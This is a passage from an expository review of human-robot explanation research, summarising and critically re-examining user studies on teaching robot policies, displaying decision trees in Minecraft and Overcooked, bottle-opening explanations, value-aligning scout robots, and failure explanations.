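The software tracks the learner's beliefs with a particle filter, a large set of guesses about the weights the learner has in mind. Each demonstration or answer makes the guesses that fit it count more and the others count less. For example, a learner who predicts a detour in grid B seems to believe that the penalty for mud is greater than 4. The software would then look for an example that puts an upper limit on the penalty, since another example of the robot avoiding mud would teach this learner little.

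The study compared three versions with 68 people in each. Everyone learned the delivery policy and a harder one, in which a robot decides whether fetching a skateboard is worth the walk. The researchers measured regret, the reward lost by following the learner's predicted path instead of the best one. In grid B, predicting the detour gives a regret of 8 − 7, or 1 point.

| Version | Average regret |
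|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.42 |
| Demonstrations, tests and corrections | 0.29 |
| Full loop, with extra demonstrations and repeated tests | 0.24 |

Regret was 43% lower with the full loop than with demonstrations alone. Most of the difference came from the skateboard task, where regret was 0.33 with the full loop and 0.62 with demonstrations alone. The versions had the same median number of demonstrations and tests, so the gain did not come from longer lessons.

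It is less clear whether choosing examples for each learner caused the improvement. The middle version accounted for most of it, and its result did not differ significantly from either of the others. People who took tests during the lessons also practised the kind of question asked at the end, which may have helped them regardless of which demonstrations came next.

Learners did not notice the benefit, and their ratings of understanding did not differ significantly between the versions. In the skateboard task, people rated the middle version less usable than demonstrations alone (an average of 2.64 versus 3.21 out of 5). Some wanted more demonstrations after a test had exposed their confusion. *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations* (Lee, 2024), a thesis covering the whole series of experiments, concludes that the best teaching method probably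 depends on the task.

### Learning from wrong paths

Mathematics teachers sometimes show pupils an incorrect solution and ask them to explain and correct it. Some classroom studies found that this helped pupils more on a later test than on an immediate one. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, a thesis posted online in August 2026, applied the idea to the delivery and skateboard policies. All 39 participants saw the same demonstrations and practice grids, which came from the work of Lee and colleagues, but they answered the practice tests in different ways:

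- The control group, with 14 people, predicted the robot's path.
- The self-explanation group, with 13 people, predicted the path and explained their reasoning in writing.
- The erroneous-example group, with 12 people, saw a wrong path, explained the mistake, then drew and explained the correct path.

The wrong paths were common mistakes from the earlier research, such as cutting through mud because people thought it carried a smaller penalty than two steps. Anyone who answered a practice test incorrectly saw the right path. Participants took a final test immediately after the lessons, and 30 of them returned for another one 24 to 36 hours later.

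The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. The groups did not differ significantly in correct answers or regret on either test, nor did they differ significantly in their ratings of the lessons or reported effort. Narayan instead points to trends between the two tests. The average number of correct answers rose in the self-explanation and erroneous-example groups and fell in the control group, and regret fell most in the self-explanation group.

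These trends are weak evidence that the methods help people remember a policy. If the methods made no difference, the groups' changes would still differ at least this much about 59% of the time for correct answers and 23% of the time for regret. Five of the 13 people in the self-explanation group did not return, compared with two in each of the other groups. The self-explanation group's large fall in regret comes from the remaining eight people, and one or two of them could have produced much of it. Narayan acknowledges that the data do not establish a benefit and estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per group, and possibly 40.

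Narayan sorted the 25 people who wrote explanations by their most common kind of reasoning. Fifteen mostly discussed costs and rewards, as the teaching method assumes learners do, and they generally predicted better than the others. Lee and colleagues warned in 2021 that telling people which features affect the score may encourage this kind of reasoning. Only two people mostly copied paths they had already seen, too few to show whether such learners need different examples.

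## Building a house with an agent that displays its policy

Paleja and colleagues ran two Minecraft experiments in 2021. The first tested whether displaying the agent's policy helped observers understand it. The second tested whether the same display helped players finish the house sooner, even though they had to look away from the task to read it.

The house has four levels and nearly 90 parts, made from two kinds of wood and two kinds of stone. Only the player can build. The agent chops wood, mines stone, makes planks, sticks and tools, and leaves its spare materials in a shared chest. The player can do these jobs too, so the pair may waste time collecting the same materials. The player can't send the agent messages, but can see the agent's view of the game in a second window.

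### Two small trees

The agent first uses an inference tree to work out what the player is doing, such as building, chopping or crafting. It then uses an action tree, which combines this with other facts about the game, to select its next job. Each tree reaches its answer after two questions. The inference tree stays the same throughout, but the action tree changes with each of the five phases of the house, so a player would have to learn six trees to know the entire policy.

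An invented action tree shows what a player could learn from one:

| Is the player crafting? | Second question | Agent's action |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Does the agent have a pickaxe? Yes | Mine cobblestone |
| Yes | Does the agent have a pickaxe? No | Craft a pickaxe |
| No | Is there plenty of wood in the chest? Yes | Mine andesite |
| No | Is there plenty of wood in the chest? No | Chop birch wood |

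Suppose the player is crafting and the agent has no pickaxe. The status display shows two short phrases, "Human is Crafting" and "Craft Pickaxe". The tree display shows both trees, with the active branches highlighted. Either display lets the player see what the agent is doing now, but with the tree the player can also work out that the agent will mine cobblestone next if the player keeps crafting, and will switch to andesite or birch if the player stops. The agent takes no orders, but a player who understands the tree can steer it by changing their own actions.

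Paleja and colleagues designed the trees by hand and adjusted them in a pilot with 30 people to make the agent highly cooperative. They treated the trees as stand-ins for ones that a learning algorithm might produce. The learning scout robot, by contrast, generated its tree from a policy it had learned. The Minecraft results therefore apply to small trees that exactly show a policy already suited to the player.

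### What observers understood

The 48 observers in the first study saw all three conditions: no explanation, the status phrases and the tree. Each recorded game lasted about ten minutes and stopped every two minutes for multiple-choice questions about the three levels of situation awareness.

| Level | Example of a question | Status phrases compared with no explanation | Tree compared with no explanation |
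|---|---|---|---|
| 1, perception | How much wood is in the chest? | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| 2, comprehension | Can the agent craft an axe under its current strategy? | Better | Better |
| 3, projection | What will the agent do after its current action? | No significant difference | Better |

Perception did not improve, probably because the recordings already included both players' views of the game. For comprehension, the tree was also significantly better than the phrases. For projection, only the tree was significantly better than no explanation. This does not show that the tree was better than the phrases, because scores for the phrases could have fallen between the other two.

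The gain in projection was modest. The reported test statistic implies that the type of display accounted for about 8% of the variation in projection scores, after allowing for differences between people. The comprehension result is stronger statistically, but some of the questions were close to the content of the tree, such as whether the agent considers having a pickaxe when it makes a decision. Someone who remembered the word "pickaxe" from the tree could answer correctly without knowing how having one affected the agent's choice.

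### Building times

The second study had 30 participants aged 18 to 23, all with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience. Each participant first built the house alone while the agent stood still, then built it three more times with the agent's help, once in each condition, in random order. The researchers told them they were working with three different agents, although all three ran the same program. Before using the tree, participants answered questions that checked whether they could read one.

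The researchers also varied how much of the policy people saw. Half the participants saw explanations of both the inference and the action, and the other half saw only the action part.

The times from the solo build fell into two clusters. Paleja and colleagues called the 17 faster builders experts and the 13 slower ones novices, and found different effects in the two groups:

- Novices finished significantly faster with the status phrases than with no explanation or with the tree. The tree did not make them faster than no explanation.
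- Experts took significantly longer with explanations than without. This comparison combined the phrases and the tree, so it does not show whether each of them slowed experts down.
- Experts who saw both parts of the policy took significantly longer than experts who saw only the action part. The amount of information made no significant difference to novices.

Paleja and colleagues attribute this pattern to the attention that explanations require. An explanation saves time when it prevents duplicated work, but it also takes time to read. In an invented example, a player who checks the display 60 times would spend 30 seconds reading phrases that take half a second each, or 120 seconds reading trees that take two seconds each.

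| | Time saved by better coordination | Time spent reading | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice with phrases | 90 seconds | 30 seconds | 60 seconds faster |
| Novice with tree | 120 seconds | 120 seconds | No change |
| Expert with phrases | 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 10 seconds slower |
| Expert with tree | 20 seconds | 120 seconds | 100 seconds slower |

Experts benefit less in this example because they can already guess what a cooperative agent will do. The novice understands more with the tree than with the phrases, but the time spent reading the tree cancels out the benefit.

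The evidence for this mechanism is indirect. The researchers did not record where people looked, and participants' workload ratings did not differ significantly between conditions. Experts might also have lost time by changing a good building routine to fit in with the agent, even if reading the display took very little time.

A similar study by Fernandes and Sardinha in 2026 also found no significant difference in cognitive load. Their experienced players tended to do worse with explanations, but this trend was not significant. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations interfere with smooth coordination rather than demanding too much mental effort. Players who heard explanations as audio improved fastest over repeated games, although their best scores were no higher than those of players without explanations. The Minecraft study had only one game per condition, so it could have missed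 this kind of benefit.

### Experts and novices

The division into experts and novices is the weakest part of the Minecraft result, because the researchers made it after they had collected the data. The solo build came before any explanation, so the explanations could not have affected who counted as an expert. But a different cutoff would have moved some people between groups, and with groups of 13 and 17, even a few moves could affect the result. The paper reports the effect of the explanations on building time for each group, but not for all 30 participants together.

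The test behind the experts' slowdown also appears to overstate the evidence. It has 33 degrees of freedom, which fits 34 measurements, two from each of the 17 experts. Each measurement seems to be the difference between an expert's time with one of the explanations and their time without one. If an expert built unusually fast without an explanation, both differences would suggest a slowdown, so they should not count as independent evidence.

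A rough correction is to average the two differences for each expert. If the differences have a correlation of 0.5, the test statistic falls from 2.09 to about 1.7. With 17 people, it would have to exceed 2.12 to be significant at the 5% level. The slowdown may be real, but this experiment alone does not establish it.

The novices' gain from the status phrases is better supported because the test compares each person's times across all three conditions. Practice could still have distorted the result, because everyone built the same house four times and presumably got faster. Three conditions can be ordered in six ways, and 13 people cannot be divided evenly among them. If more novices used the phrases in their last build than in their first, practice would make the phrases look more useful than they were.

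Even the novices knew the game's controls and had just built the house alone. The study therefore provides little evidence about people who are still learning the job, who might need more help from an explanation but have even less attention to spare for it.

Paleja and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary the length of the explanations separately from their content. The tree adds the conditions behind each action, but it also takes up more space and longer to read. A tree with a single question might have helped the novices, and a long status report might have slowed them down. The comparison between the whole policy and its action part has the same problem, because showing the inference adds both information and a second panel to read. To separate the two effects, an experiment would need short and long versions of both kinds of explanation.

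### Higher ratings for the agent with the tree

Neither group built significantly faster with the tree, but people rated the agent with the tree more highly than the agent without an explanation. They considered it more intelligent, felt closer to it, rated its qualities as a teammate more highly and reported a better working relationship. The status phrases, which had helped the novices, improved only the rating of closeness.

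Trust was significantly higher with the tree than with no explanation, but only among the 15 people who saw just the action part of the policy. Ratings of likability, the agent's contribution and how smoothly the pair worked together did not differ significantly between conditions.

All three agents had the same policy, so a higher intelligence rating cannot be due to a more capable program. A visible decision tree may make an agent look more sophisticated. It could also have helped people judge the agent more fairly by showing them reasoning they could not see before.

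### Editing the policy between rounds

*Interpretable Artificial Intelligence for Personalized Human-Robot Collaboration* (Paleja, 2023), a doctoral thesis that includes the Minecraft studies, concludes that trees may be the wrong way to communicate during a task. It proposes that a robot should explain less when it behaves as expected or its teammate is busy, and more when the teammate is idle.

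Another solution is to show the tree when nobody is working. Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, let people inspect an agent's policy between rounds of a cooking game, and let some of them change it. The game was a version of Overcooked-AI, in which two cooks score points by preparing and delivering soup. Each pair worked in two kitchens:

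- In the forced-coordination kitchen, a barrier separates the cooks, so they have to pass each other what they need.
- In the optional-collaboration kitchen, each cook can work alone, but a soup that mixes onions and tomatoes earns 50 points and a soup with one ingredient earns 30.

The researchers wanted people to be able to edit the policy because agents trained for this game can be rigid. They tried one such agent, from earlier research, in a ring-shaped kitchen where the quickest method is to pass ingredients across a central counter. When the human put an ingredient on the counter, the agent froze for about 80% of the remaining time and the pair scored 0. When the human worked separately instead, as the agent did, they scored 40. An explanation might have helped the human learn sooner to work separately, but it would not have enabled the agent to pass ingredients across the counter.

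#### Training a tree small enough to read

The researchers wrote a readable, cooperative policy for the Minecraft study, but the agent in the cooking game had to learn one. That agent chose among jobs such as fetching an onion, using 13 yes-or-no facts about what each cook was holding and the state of the pots and counters.

Small trees are easy to read but hard to train, so the researchers began with a tree of 256 leaves, the endpoints where the agent selects an action. After training, they removed every branch that the agent could never reach. For example, if an earlier check has shown that the agent is holding an onion, a later check for the same thing has only one possible result, so the branch for the other result can be removed. This pruning left two leaves for the forced-coordination kitchen and three for the other kitchen, without changing the agent's behaviour.

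The resulting tree was the agent's actual policy, but a reader could not always predict the next action from it, because each leaf contained probabilities for several actions. Trees with a single action at each leaf performed worse in training.

The learned trees were weaker than a neural network, a black-box policy that people cannot read directly. The researchers measured both with the simulated partners from their training, and also wrote two pairs of programs for the optional-collaboration kitchen:

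| Policy | Forced coordination | Optional collaboration |
|---|---|---|
| Learned tree | 315 | 171 |
| Neural network | 403 | 295 |
| Hand-written pair working separately | – | 306 |
| Hand-written pair sharing ingredients | – | 408 |

A person who received the tree therefore started with a worse teammate, so any comparison between the tree and the neural network combines the effect of this disadvantage with the effect of being able to read the policy.

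#### Five groups

The study had 50 participants aged 18 to 32, most of them engineering students, with ten in each group. Everyone played four rounds in each kitchen and knew that the aim was to score as high as possible in the last round.

| Group | Agent's policy | What happened between rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | Tree | The player saw the tree and could change it |
| Retraining | Tree | The agent trained for five minutes using the recorded games, then the player saw the tree |
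| Viewing | Fixed tree | The player saw the tree |
| Hidden tree | The same fixed tree | The player did not see the tree |
| Black box | Fixed neural network | The player saw no explanation |

Players in the editing group could add or remove questions, change the facts the agent considered, and change its actions or their probabilities. They had no time limit and could expand the tree to as many as 16 leaves.

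The viewing and hidden-tree groups had identical agents, so the difference between them shows the effect of seeing the policy. The editing group saw the tree too, so the difference between it and the viewing group shows the effect of editing.

#### What editing added

Seeing the tree without being able to change it brought no significant improvement in either kitchen. People read it between rounds, so distraction during play cannot explain this result. Perhaps a tree with two or three leaves describes behaviour simple enough to work out by playing, or perhaps people understood the agent's weaknesses but could do little about them. With ten people per group, the study could also have missed a moderate benefit.

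In the optional-collaboration kitchen, the editing group did significantly better than the retraining, viewing and hidden-tree groups on each player's best score from the four rounds. The black-box group also beat these three groups and did not differ significantly from the editing group. Editing may therefore have made up for much of the tree's initial weakness, although a non-significant difference between two groups of ten does not show that they performed equally well.

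In the forced-coordination kitchen, the black-box group had significantly higher best scores than all four tree groups. Editing had no significant advantage over viewing. The editing group's average fell after the first round and later recovered, and several of its players eventually beat the black-box group's highest score. Paleja and colleagues think the group might have kept improving with more rounds, but four rounds are too few to tell.

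Using each player's best score may favour editing, because an agent that changes between rounds is likely to have more variable results than a fixed one, and greater variation produces a higher maximum even if the average is the same. The final round is a fairer test, because players had been told to save their best performance for it. In the optional-collaboration kitchen, the editing group still scored significantly higher than the viewing group in that round, but no longer significantly higher than the retraining or hidden-tree groups.

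The final-round result is evidence that editing the policy helps more than only seeing it, but it does not show that editors understood the agent better. They may have scored higher because they had written a better policy. They also had unlimited time to think about the kitchen while they edited, and planning their own moves could have helped them even if their edits barely improved the agent.

Scores in every group remained well below the 408 points that the two cooperative programs had earned. People familiar with decision trees improved more over the four rounds in the optional-collaboration kitchen, but self-reported gaming experience made no significant difference to final-round scores. The editing interface's average usability score was 58, though some participants gave it more than 75 and others less than 35.

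#### Ratings and complaints

In the optional-collaboration kitchen, ratings mostly followed the scores. People viewed the agent more positively in the editing and black-box groups than in the retraining and hidden-tree groups. Trust was higher in the black-box group than in the retraining and hidden-tree groups, so people were willing to trust a policy that played well even if they could not see it. In the forced-coordination kitchen, ratings did not differ significantly between groups.

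The editing group, however, described the agent more negatively than the viewing group did. According to Paleja, 41% of the editing group's descriptions in the forced-coordination kitchen were negative, compared with 6% of the viewing group's. In the other kitchen the figures were 49% and 39%. People who have tried to correct an agent may notice more of its faults, or blame it when their changes fail. One participant complained that they couldn't make the agent do what they wanted, and decided to adapt to the agent's behaviour instead.

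Paleja also warns that people may make a policy unsafe by editing it, and proposes that software check their changes. Later research has automated the editing. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a method that uses a language model to produce a readable tree for Overcooked-AI and then looks for faults in it. In one example, the software found a branch that could make the agent pick up a dish while the pot still needed ingredients. Revising the tree raised the average score with a simulated partner from 160.0 to 186.7.

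## Displaying a robot's decisions while it acts

People who only watch a robot can give a display more attention than the Minecraft players could, and video alone may not show them what the robot is doing. Pushing down on a safety cap, for example, looks much like resting a hand on it. In *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) showed people a robot opening medicine bottles, along with a live display of its decisions. The researchers asked viewers how much they trusted the robot and what they thought it would do next.

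### Learning the steps and the forces

The robot learned two models from 64 demonstrations by people wearing a glove with 26 force sensors. The bottle had an ordinary cap in 29 demonstrations, a cap that needed a push and a twist in 23, and a cap that needed a pinch and a twist in 12.

The first model is an action grammar. Its words are actions such as grasp, push, twist and pull, and its sentences are whole sequences that open a bottle. The grammar takes the form of an And-Or graph. An And-node lists steps that must all happen, and an Or-node lists alternatives with a probability for each. The learning software searches for the grammar G with the highest value of

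P(G | X) ∝ e^(−α‖G‖) × Πᵢ P(xᵢ | G)

Here X is the set of demonstrated sequences xᵢ, ‖G‖ is the size of the grammar, and α sets the penalty for size. The product favours a grammar that makes the demonstrations likely, while the penalty discourages one that merely lists every demonstration.

The second model predicts the next action from touch. A robot gripper can't copy the forces of a five-fingered hand, so the software translates between them. One neural network compresses 80 measurements of the human hand into eight numbers. A second converts the robot's four measurements (the gripper's position and three forces) into the same eight numbers. A third uses these numbers and the current action to estimate how likely a human demonstrator would be to perform each possible action next.

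The grammar keeps track of the whole sequence but can't detect whether a push has released the lock. The touch model can, because it responds to the forces, but it doesn't account for earlier steps. An algorithm called the generalized Earley parser combines the two models by searching the sequences the grammar allows for the one that is most probable under both.

Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Supplementary Materials for A tale of two explanations*, give a small grammar with two sentences. "Grasp, push, twist, pull" has a probability of 60%, and "grasp, pinch, twist, pull" has 40%. Suppose the robot has just grasped the cap and the touch model favours a pinch:

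| Next action | Grammar | Touch model | Product | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 20% |
| Pinch | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 80% |
| Twist | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0% |
| Pull | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0% |

The robot pinches the cap. Using the grammar alone, it would choose an action at random according to the probabilities and push a pinch cap in 60% of attempts.

The researchers tested the grammar alone, the touch model alone and the combination on five bottles, two of which were new to the robot. The robot made 31 attempts per bottle with each version. The combination opened significantly more bottles than either model alone. The grammar and the touch model did not differ significantly overall. The grammar did slightly better on the ordinary cap, and the touch model did better on the pinch cap. On new bottles, the grammar still performed well, but the touch model did much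 worse.

### Trust and prediction after two videos

The human experiment had 150 participants, all students, with 30 in each of five groups. Everyone watched the same two videos, in which the robot opened a bottle once and failed to open it once. The groups differed in what appeared beside the video:

- No explanation: only the video.
- Steps: the grammar's sequence of actions, which grew as the robot acted.
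- Touch: a picture of the gripper, with colours from green (no force) to red (high force).
- Both: the steps and the touch display together.
- Text summary: a sentence after each video that gave the key actions, such as how often the robot had pushed and twisted the cap.

Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the robot's ability to open a medicine bottle. Next they watched a video of a new, successful attempt without any explanation. The video stopped after each action, and they predicted the robot's next action from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

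The table sets their answers beside the success of the robot when it used the corresponding model:

| | Robot's success with this model | Average trust | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps (grammar) | About equal to touch overall | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Touch | About equal to steps overall | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Both | Significantly better than either | 82.6 | 64.4% |
| Text summary | – | 70.1 | 59.3% |
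| No explanation | – | 71.7 | 48.1% |

Participants who saw the steps, with or without the touch display, trusted the robot significantly more than those who saw the text summary or no explanation. The touch display alone did not significantly improve trust or prediction. Every group that saw the steps or the text predicted significantly better than the group that saw no explanation.

The prediction results are stronger than the trust results. Edmonds and colleagues compared pairs of the five groups at the usual 5% level, but a strict correction for all ten possible pairs would require a p-value below 0.005. The prediction gains from the steps (0.004) and from both displays (0.002) meet this threshold, but none of the differences in trust do. People made their predictions after the displays were gone, so the predictions also tested memory. However, the steps display named the actions in order,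 in nearly the same words as the answer options, so people may have learned the sequence without learning why the robot followed it.

Edmonds and colleagues treat accurate prediction as a second measure of trust, reasoning that people trust a machine more when they believe it is competent. But someone can correctly predict that a robot will make a mistake. The text group also predicted better than the group without an explanation, yet did not trust the robot more.

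It is unclear why the steps raised trust when the summary did not. In *In Robots We Trust?*, a news release from UCLA's engineering school, Edmonds draws an analogy to furniture assembly, saying people are more likely to believe someone can do it if that person lays out each step than if they just hand over the instruction pamphlet. But the summary differed from the steps display in several ways at once. It came after the action instead of during it, it contained less detail, and the researchers wrote it.

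Everyone had seen the same robot succeed once and fail once, so a trust rating of 82 is not obviously better calibrated than one of 72. The gain in trust may also be temporary. *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot* (Rosenthal and Carter, 2020) found that the effect of an explanation on trust faded as people saw more trials. The researchers detected this change by giving people a second task while they supervised the robot; survey answers did not reveal it.

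### The most trusted explanation and the most useful model

Edmonds and colleagues conclude that the model that contributes most to trust need not be the one that contributes most to performance. The clearest support is that adding the touch model to the grammar made the robot significantly more successful, but adding the touch display to the steps display raised average trust by only 0.7 points and correct predictions by only 0.3 percentage points. Edmonds and his co-author Yixin Zhu argue in Smithsonian magazine's *A New Study Finds People Prefer Robots That Explain Themselves* that designers therefore have to plan for both performance and explanation from the start.

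The evidence that the two models rank in opposite orders for the robot's success and for participants' trust is weaker. Across all five bottles, neither model mattered more to the robot's success. The touch model had a clear advantage only on the pinch cap, and the sample explanations describe pushing and twisting, so participants apparently never watched the robot open that bottle. The 6-point difference in trust between the steps and touch displays was not significant. Based on the published standard deviations, the true difference could be anywhere from about 3 points in favour of touch to 15 in favour of the steps.

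The experiment also compared two particular displays, and how useful a model is to viewers depends on how it is displayed. Viewers have to interpret the colours on a gripper. The researchers excluded 13 people who failed a comprehension test on the touch display, so an average viewer might get even less from it. A message such as "the cap has not moved down yet" would be based on the same forces and might be easier to understand.

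Participants in this study didn't depend on the robot and couldn't affect what it did, so the ratings measure beliefs about the robot, not how well people would work with it. In two later studies from the same laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, participants did part of the task themselves.

### A cooking robot that explains when its partner leaves the plan

Gao, Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Mind Modeling for Explanation Generation in Complex Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, built a cooking game in which a person and a robot make apple juice. They must fetch apples, slice them, put three slices in the juicer and deliver the juice. A person who makes no unnecessary moves needs 62 actions.

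The robot represents the task as an And-Or graph, like the bottle-opening robot. It divides the jobs so that the pair finish as soon as possible, which gives it an expected job for the user at each moment. It then estimates which job the user is really doing. For each candidate job, the software simulates the path the user would take and compares it with the user's actual path. It updates the probability of the job as follows:

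new probability ∝ e^(−d/T) × λⁿ × old probability

Here, *d* is the difference between the two paths, and T controls how strongly that difference counts. The variable *n* is the number of times the robot has already explained this job, and λ is greater than 1, so the robot assumes that an explanation makes the user more likely to do the job.

The numbers in this example are invented. The plan requires the user to fetch an apple, but the user walks towards the juicer. The robot at first considers the two jobs equally likely. The path factor e^(−d/T) is 0.2 for the apple and 0.8 for the juicer, so the probability that the user is fetching an apple falls to 20%. If the threshold is 30%, the robot explains because the probability is below it. If λ is 2 and the user's next movement fits both jobs equally well, the probability rises to (2 × 0.2) ÷ (2 × 0.2 + 0.8), or 33%, and the robot stops explaining.

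The explanation gives each partner's current goal and action, with pictures of the kitchen before and after the action. If the user carries on with another job anyway, the robot replans around that choice.

#### Completion times and ratings

Gao and colleagues divided 29 students into three groups. One group received explanations when the system's estimate of the user's job differed from the plan. Another received them whenever the user had done nothing for 9.3 seconds, a delay based on how long people in a preliminary study waited before asking for help. The control group received none. Each pair made two orders of juice.

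The researchers report that explanations based on the user's estimated job made the first order faster, but their statistics do not support this. The overall test found no significant difference between the three groups (p = 0.152). The claim depends on a follow-up Tukey test against the control group, and its reported p-value of 0.044 is incompatible with the overall result. With three groups, the squared *t* statistic for any pair cannot exceed twice the overall F statistic. F was 2.038, so *t* can be at most 2.02, which would give a Tukey p-value above 0.10.

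Times for the second order were similar in all three groups (p = 0.658), so any benefit probably disappears once people have done the task themselves.

The researchers also excluded two people in the control group who got lost and never finished, which left seven in that group and ten in each of the others. Excluding them makes the control group look faster than it was. Everyone who received explanations finished. If the failures were unrelated to explanations, both would still occur in the control group about 9% of the time, so they are only weak evidence that explanations help.

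People whose robot tracked their likely job rated it as more helpful than people in either of the other groups did, and they were more likely to think that the pair worked efficiently. The comparison with the 9.3-second rule matters most because it shows whether estimating the user's job is better than waiting for a pause. The advantage was significant for both ratings but not for the time taken, so the study did not establish that people worked faster with better-timed explanations.

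Because each explanation also told the user what to do, any gain in speed could have come from following directions rather than understanding the robot. Gao and colleagues did not test whether users could predict the robot's actions.

A later study, *Exploring Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested whether this kind of robot affects people's decisions. It compared three robots in an online maze task. One was neutral, one explained its reasoning in technical terms, and one behaved as if it understood the user's thoughts. The third influenced people's decisions and made their trust more appropriate.

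### Scouts that learn their commander's priorities

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes robots that learn how much each goal matters to a human commander, whereas the cooking robot treated the user's departures from its plan as mistakes. The commander sends three robot scouts across an unexplored map of 20 by 20 squares. The scouts have to reach the far corner while balancing four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring and collecting resources. Only the commander knows the importance of each goal, expressed as percentages that add up to 100. The scouts start by assuming 25% for each.

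In each round, every scout proposes a route and the commander accepts or rejects it. The scouts always propose the plan they currently rate highest. They might learn more from a more uncertain proposal, but it would give the commander a false impression of their priorities.

#### Learning from a rejection

The scouts assume that the commander is more likely to accept a proposal if it serves the true priorities. A simplified form of their model is:

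P(accept) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × w · Δ))

The symbol *w* stands for the four priorities, and Δ is the change the proposal would make to each goal. The number β sets how consistently the commander chooses the better option.

Suppose, with invented numbers and β = 1, that a detour to a suspicious device gains 8 points for investigation and loses 4 for time:

| Priorities | Value of the detour | Chance of acceptance | Chance of rejection |
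|---|---|---|---|
| 25% for each goal | 0.25 × 8 − 0.25 × 4 = 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 70% for time, 10% for each of the others | 0.1 × 8 − 0.7 × 4 = −2 | 12% | 88% |

If the commander rejects the detour, the second set of priorities explains the answer much better, so the scouts shift their estimate towards saving time.

The scouts also assume that the commander is trying to teach them. Three proposals allow eight combinations of answers, and a good teacher would choose the one that moves the scouts' estimate closest to the truth. The scouts compare what they learned from the commander's answers with what they would have learned from each of the other seven combinations, and adjust their estimate further.

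#### Three amounts of explanation

Yuan and colleagues analysed data from 135 students, 45 in each of three groups. One group saw only the proposed routes. A second also saw a brief reason for each route, for example that it was among the best 1% for saving time. The full-explanation group saw all of this, as well as how a route would compromise the other goals and how the scouts' estimate of the priorities was changing. The scouts used the same learning method in every group.

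The researchers measured learning with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings. Four goals form six pairs, and τ is the fraction of those pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the fraction they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and unrelated rankings average 0.

| | Proposals only | Brief explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the scouts' estimate and the true priorities (τ) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
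| Equivalent share of pairs in the right order, ignoring ties | 60% | 70% | 75% |
| Average rounds | 15.4 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Average playing time (minutes) | 20.8 | 22.5 | 32.3 |

The scouts learned significantly more from commanders who received explanations, and the difference appeared within the first quarter of the game. Since the learning method was the same, the improvement must have come from the commanders' answers. An explanation tells the commander that a scout chose a route to save time, for example, so the commander can reject that reason without having to guess it. Edmonds (2021), in *Learning How and Why*, reports the same advantage for explanations in an earlier version of the experiment with 35 people.

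The exact size of the advantage is uncertain because the researchers excluded 13 people whose τ values were unusually high or low: four from the proposals-only group, two from the brief group and seven from the full group. Excluding people based on the outcome can make differences between groups look clearer than they are.

#### Understanding the scouts without teaching them better

Every two rounds, commanders estimated the scouts' current priorities. Commanders who received full explanations were significantly more accurate than both other groups from the middle of the game onwards. Those who received brief explanations were more accurate than the proposals-only group only at the end, and the proposals-only group did not improve at all. Watching the scouts' choices was therefore not enough to reveal their priorities. But full explanations had an advantage in this test because they described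 the estimates that the commanders had to judge.

This better understanding did not help commanders teach the scouts, which learned about as much from people with brief explanations as from people with full ones. Yuan and colleagues suggest that commanders may have had no attention left for the extra detail, or that eight possible answers are too few to make use of it. Games with full explanations also took 44% longer than games with brief ones, for about the same number of rounds. The brief explanation was therefore the better choice for a commander who only has to accept or reject routes. The full one might be worth the extra time if the commander had to predict what the scouts would do or give them detailed orders.

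The study comes closer to joint work than the bottle experiment did, because the explanations changed what people did and people's answers changed the robots. But Yuan and colleagues left the effect on task performance to later research, so it is unclear how much the scouts' better estimates improved the mission. A scout with the wrong priorities may still choose the right route if one route is best for several goals.

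Trust did not differ significantly between the three groups. The scouts always reached their destination and were unlikely to make a disastrous mistake, so even commanders without explanations had little reason to distrust them.

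## Explaining failures to the person who must fix them

When a household or warehouse robot stops working, the nearest person may know nothing about robotics but still has to find the fault and give the right help. The same visible failure can need different remedies. For example, when a robot fails to pick up a screw, someone may have to clear its view if it can't see the screw, or move the screw closer if it can't reach. A confidence figure doesn't distinguish between these cases. The military students who saw one made better decisions but were worse at naming the scout robot's faulty parts.

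### The failed action, its cause and the step before it

Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2020), in *Explainable AI for System Failures*, tested failure explanations on 45 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants watched videos of a simulated Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, as it tried to move an object such as a milk carton from a dining table to a kitchen counter. It failed in three ways, each with two possible causes:

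- It could not find the object, because something was hiding it or because it was not there.
- It could not move its arm to the object, because the object was too far away or too close to others.
- It could not drive to the object, because it was lost or because its motors were malfunctioning.

One group received no explanation, another learned which action had failed, and a third also learned the cause of the failure, which the researchers call context. After each of 12 videos, participants had to identify the failed action and a remedy. Both kinds of explanation led to more correct answers on both questions than no explanation. Participants who learned the cause also identified significantly more correct remedies than those who learned only the action.

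Knowing which action failed narrows the possible causes from six to two. Someone told only that the robot could not find the milk still has to guess whether to move another object out of the way or bring a carton. People told only the failed action were more confident that they knew which action had failed than people given no explanation, but they did not find it significantly easier to choose a remedy.

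Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, then tested whether it also helps to mention the robot's last successful action, which they call history. They compared five conditions:

| Condition | Message about a hidden object, shortened |
|---|---|
| No explanation | – |
| Action | Could not find the object |
| Action and cause | Could not find the object because it is hidden |
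| Action and history | Finished scanning but could not find the object |
| Action, cause and history | Finished scanning but could not find the object because it is hidden |

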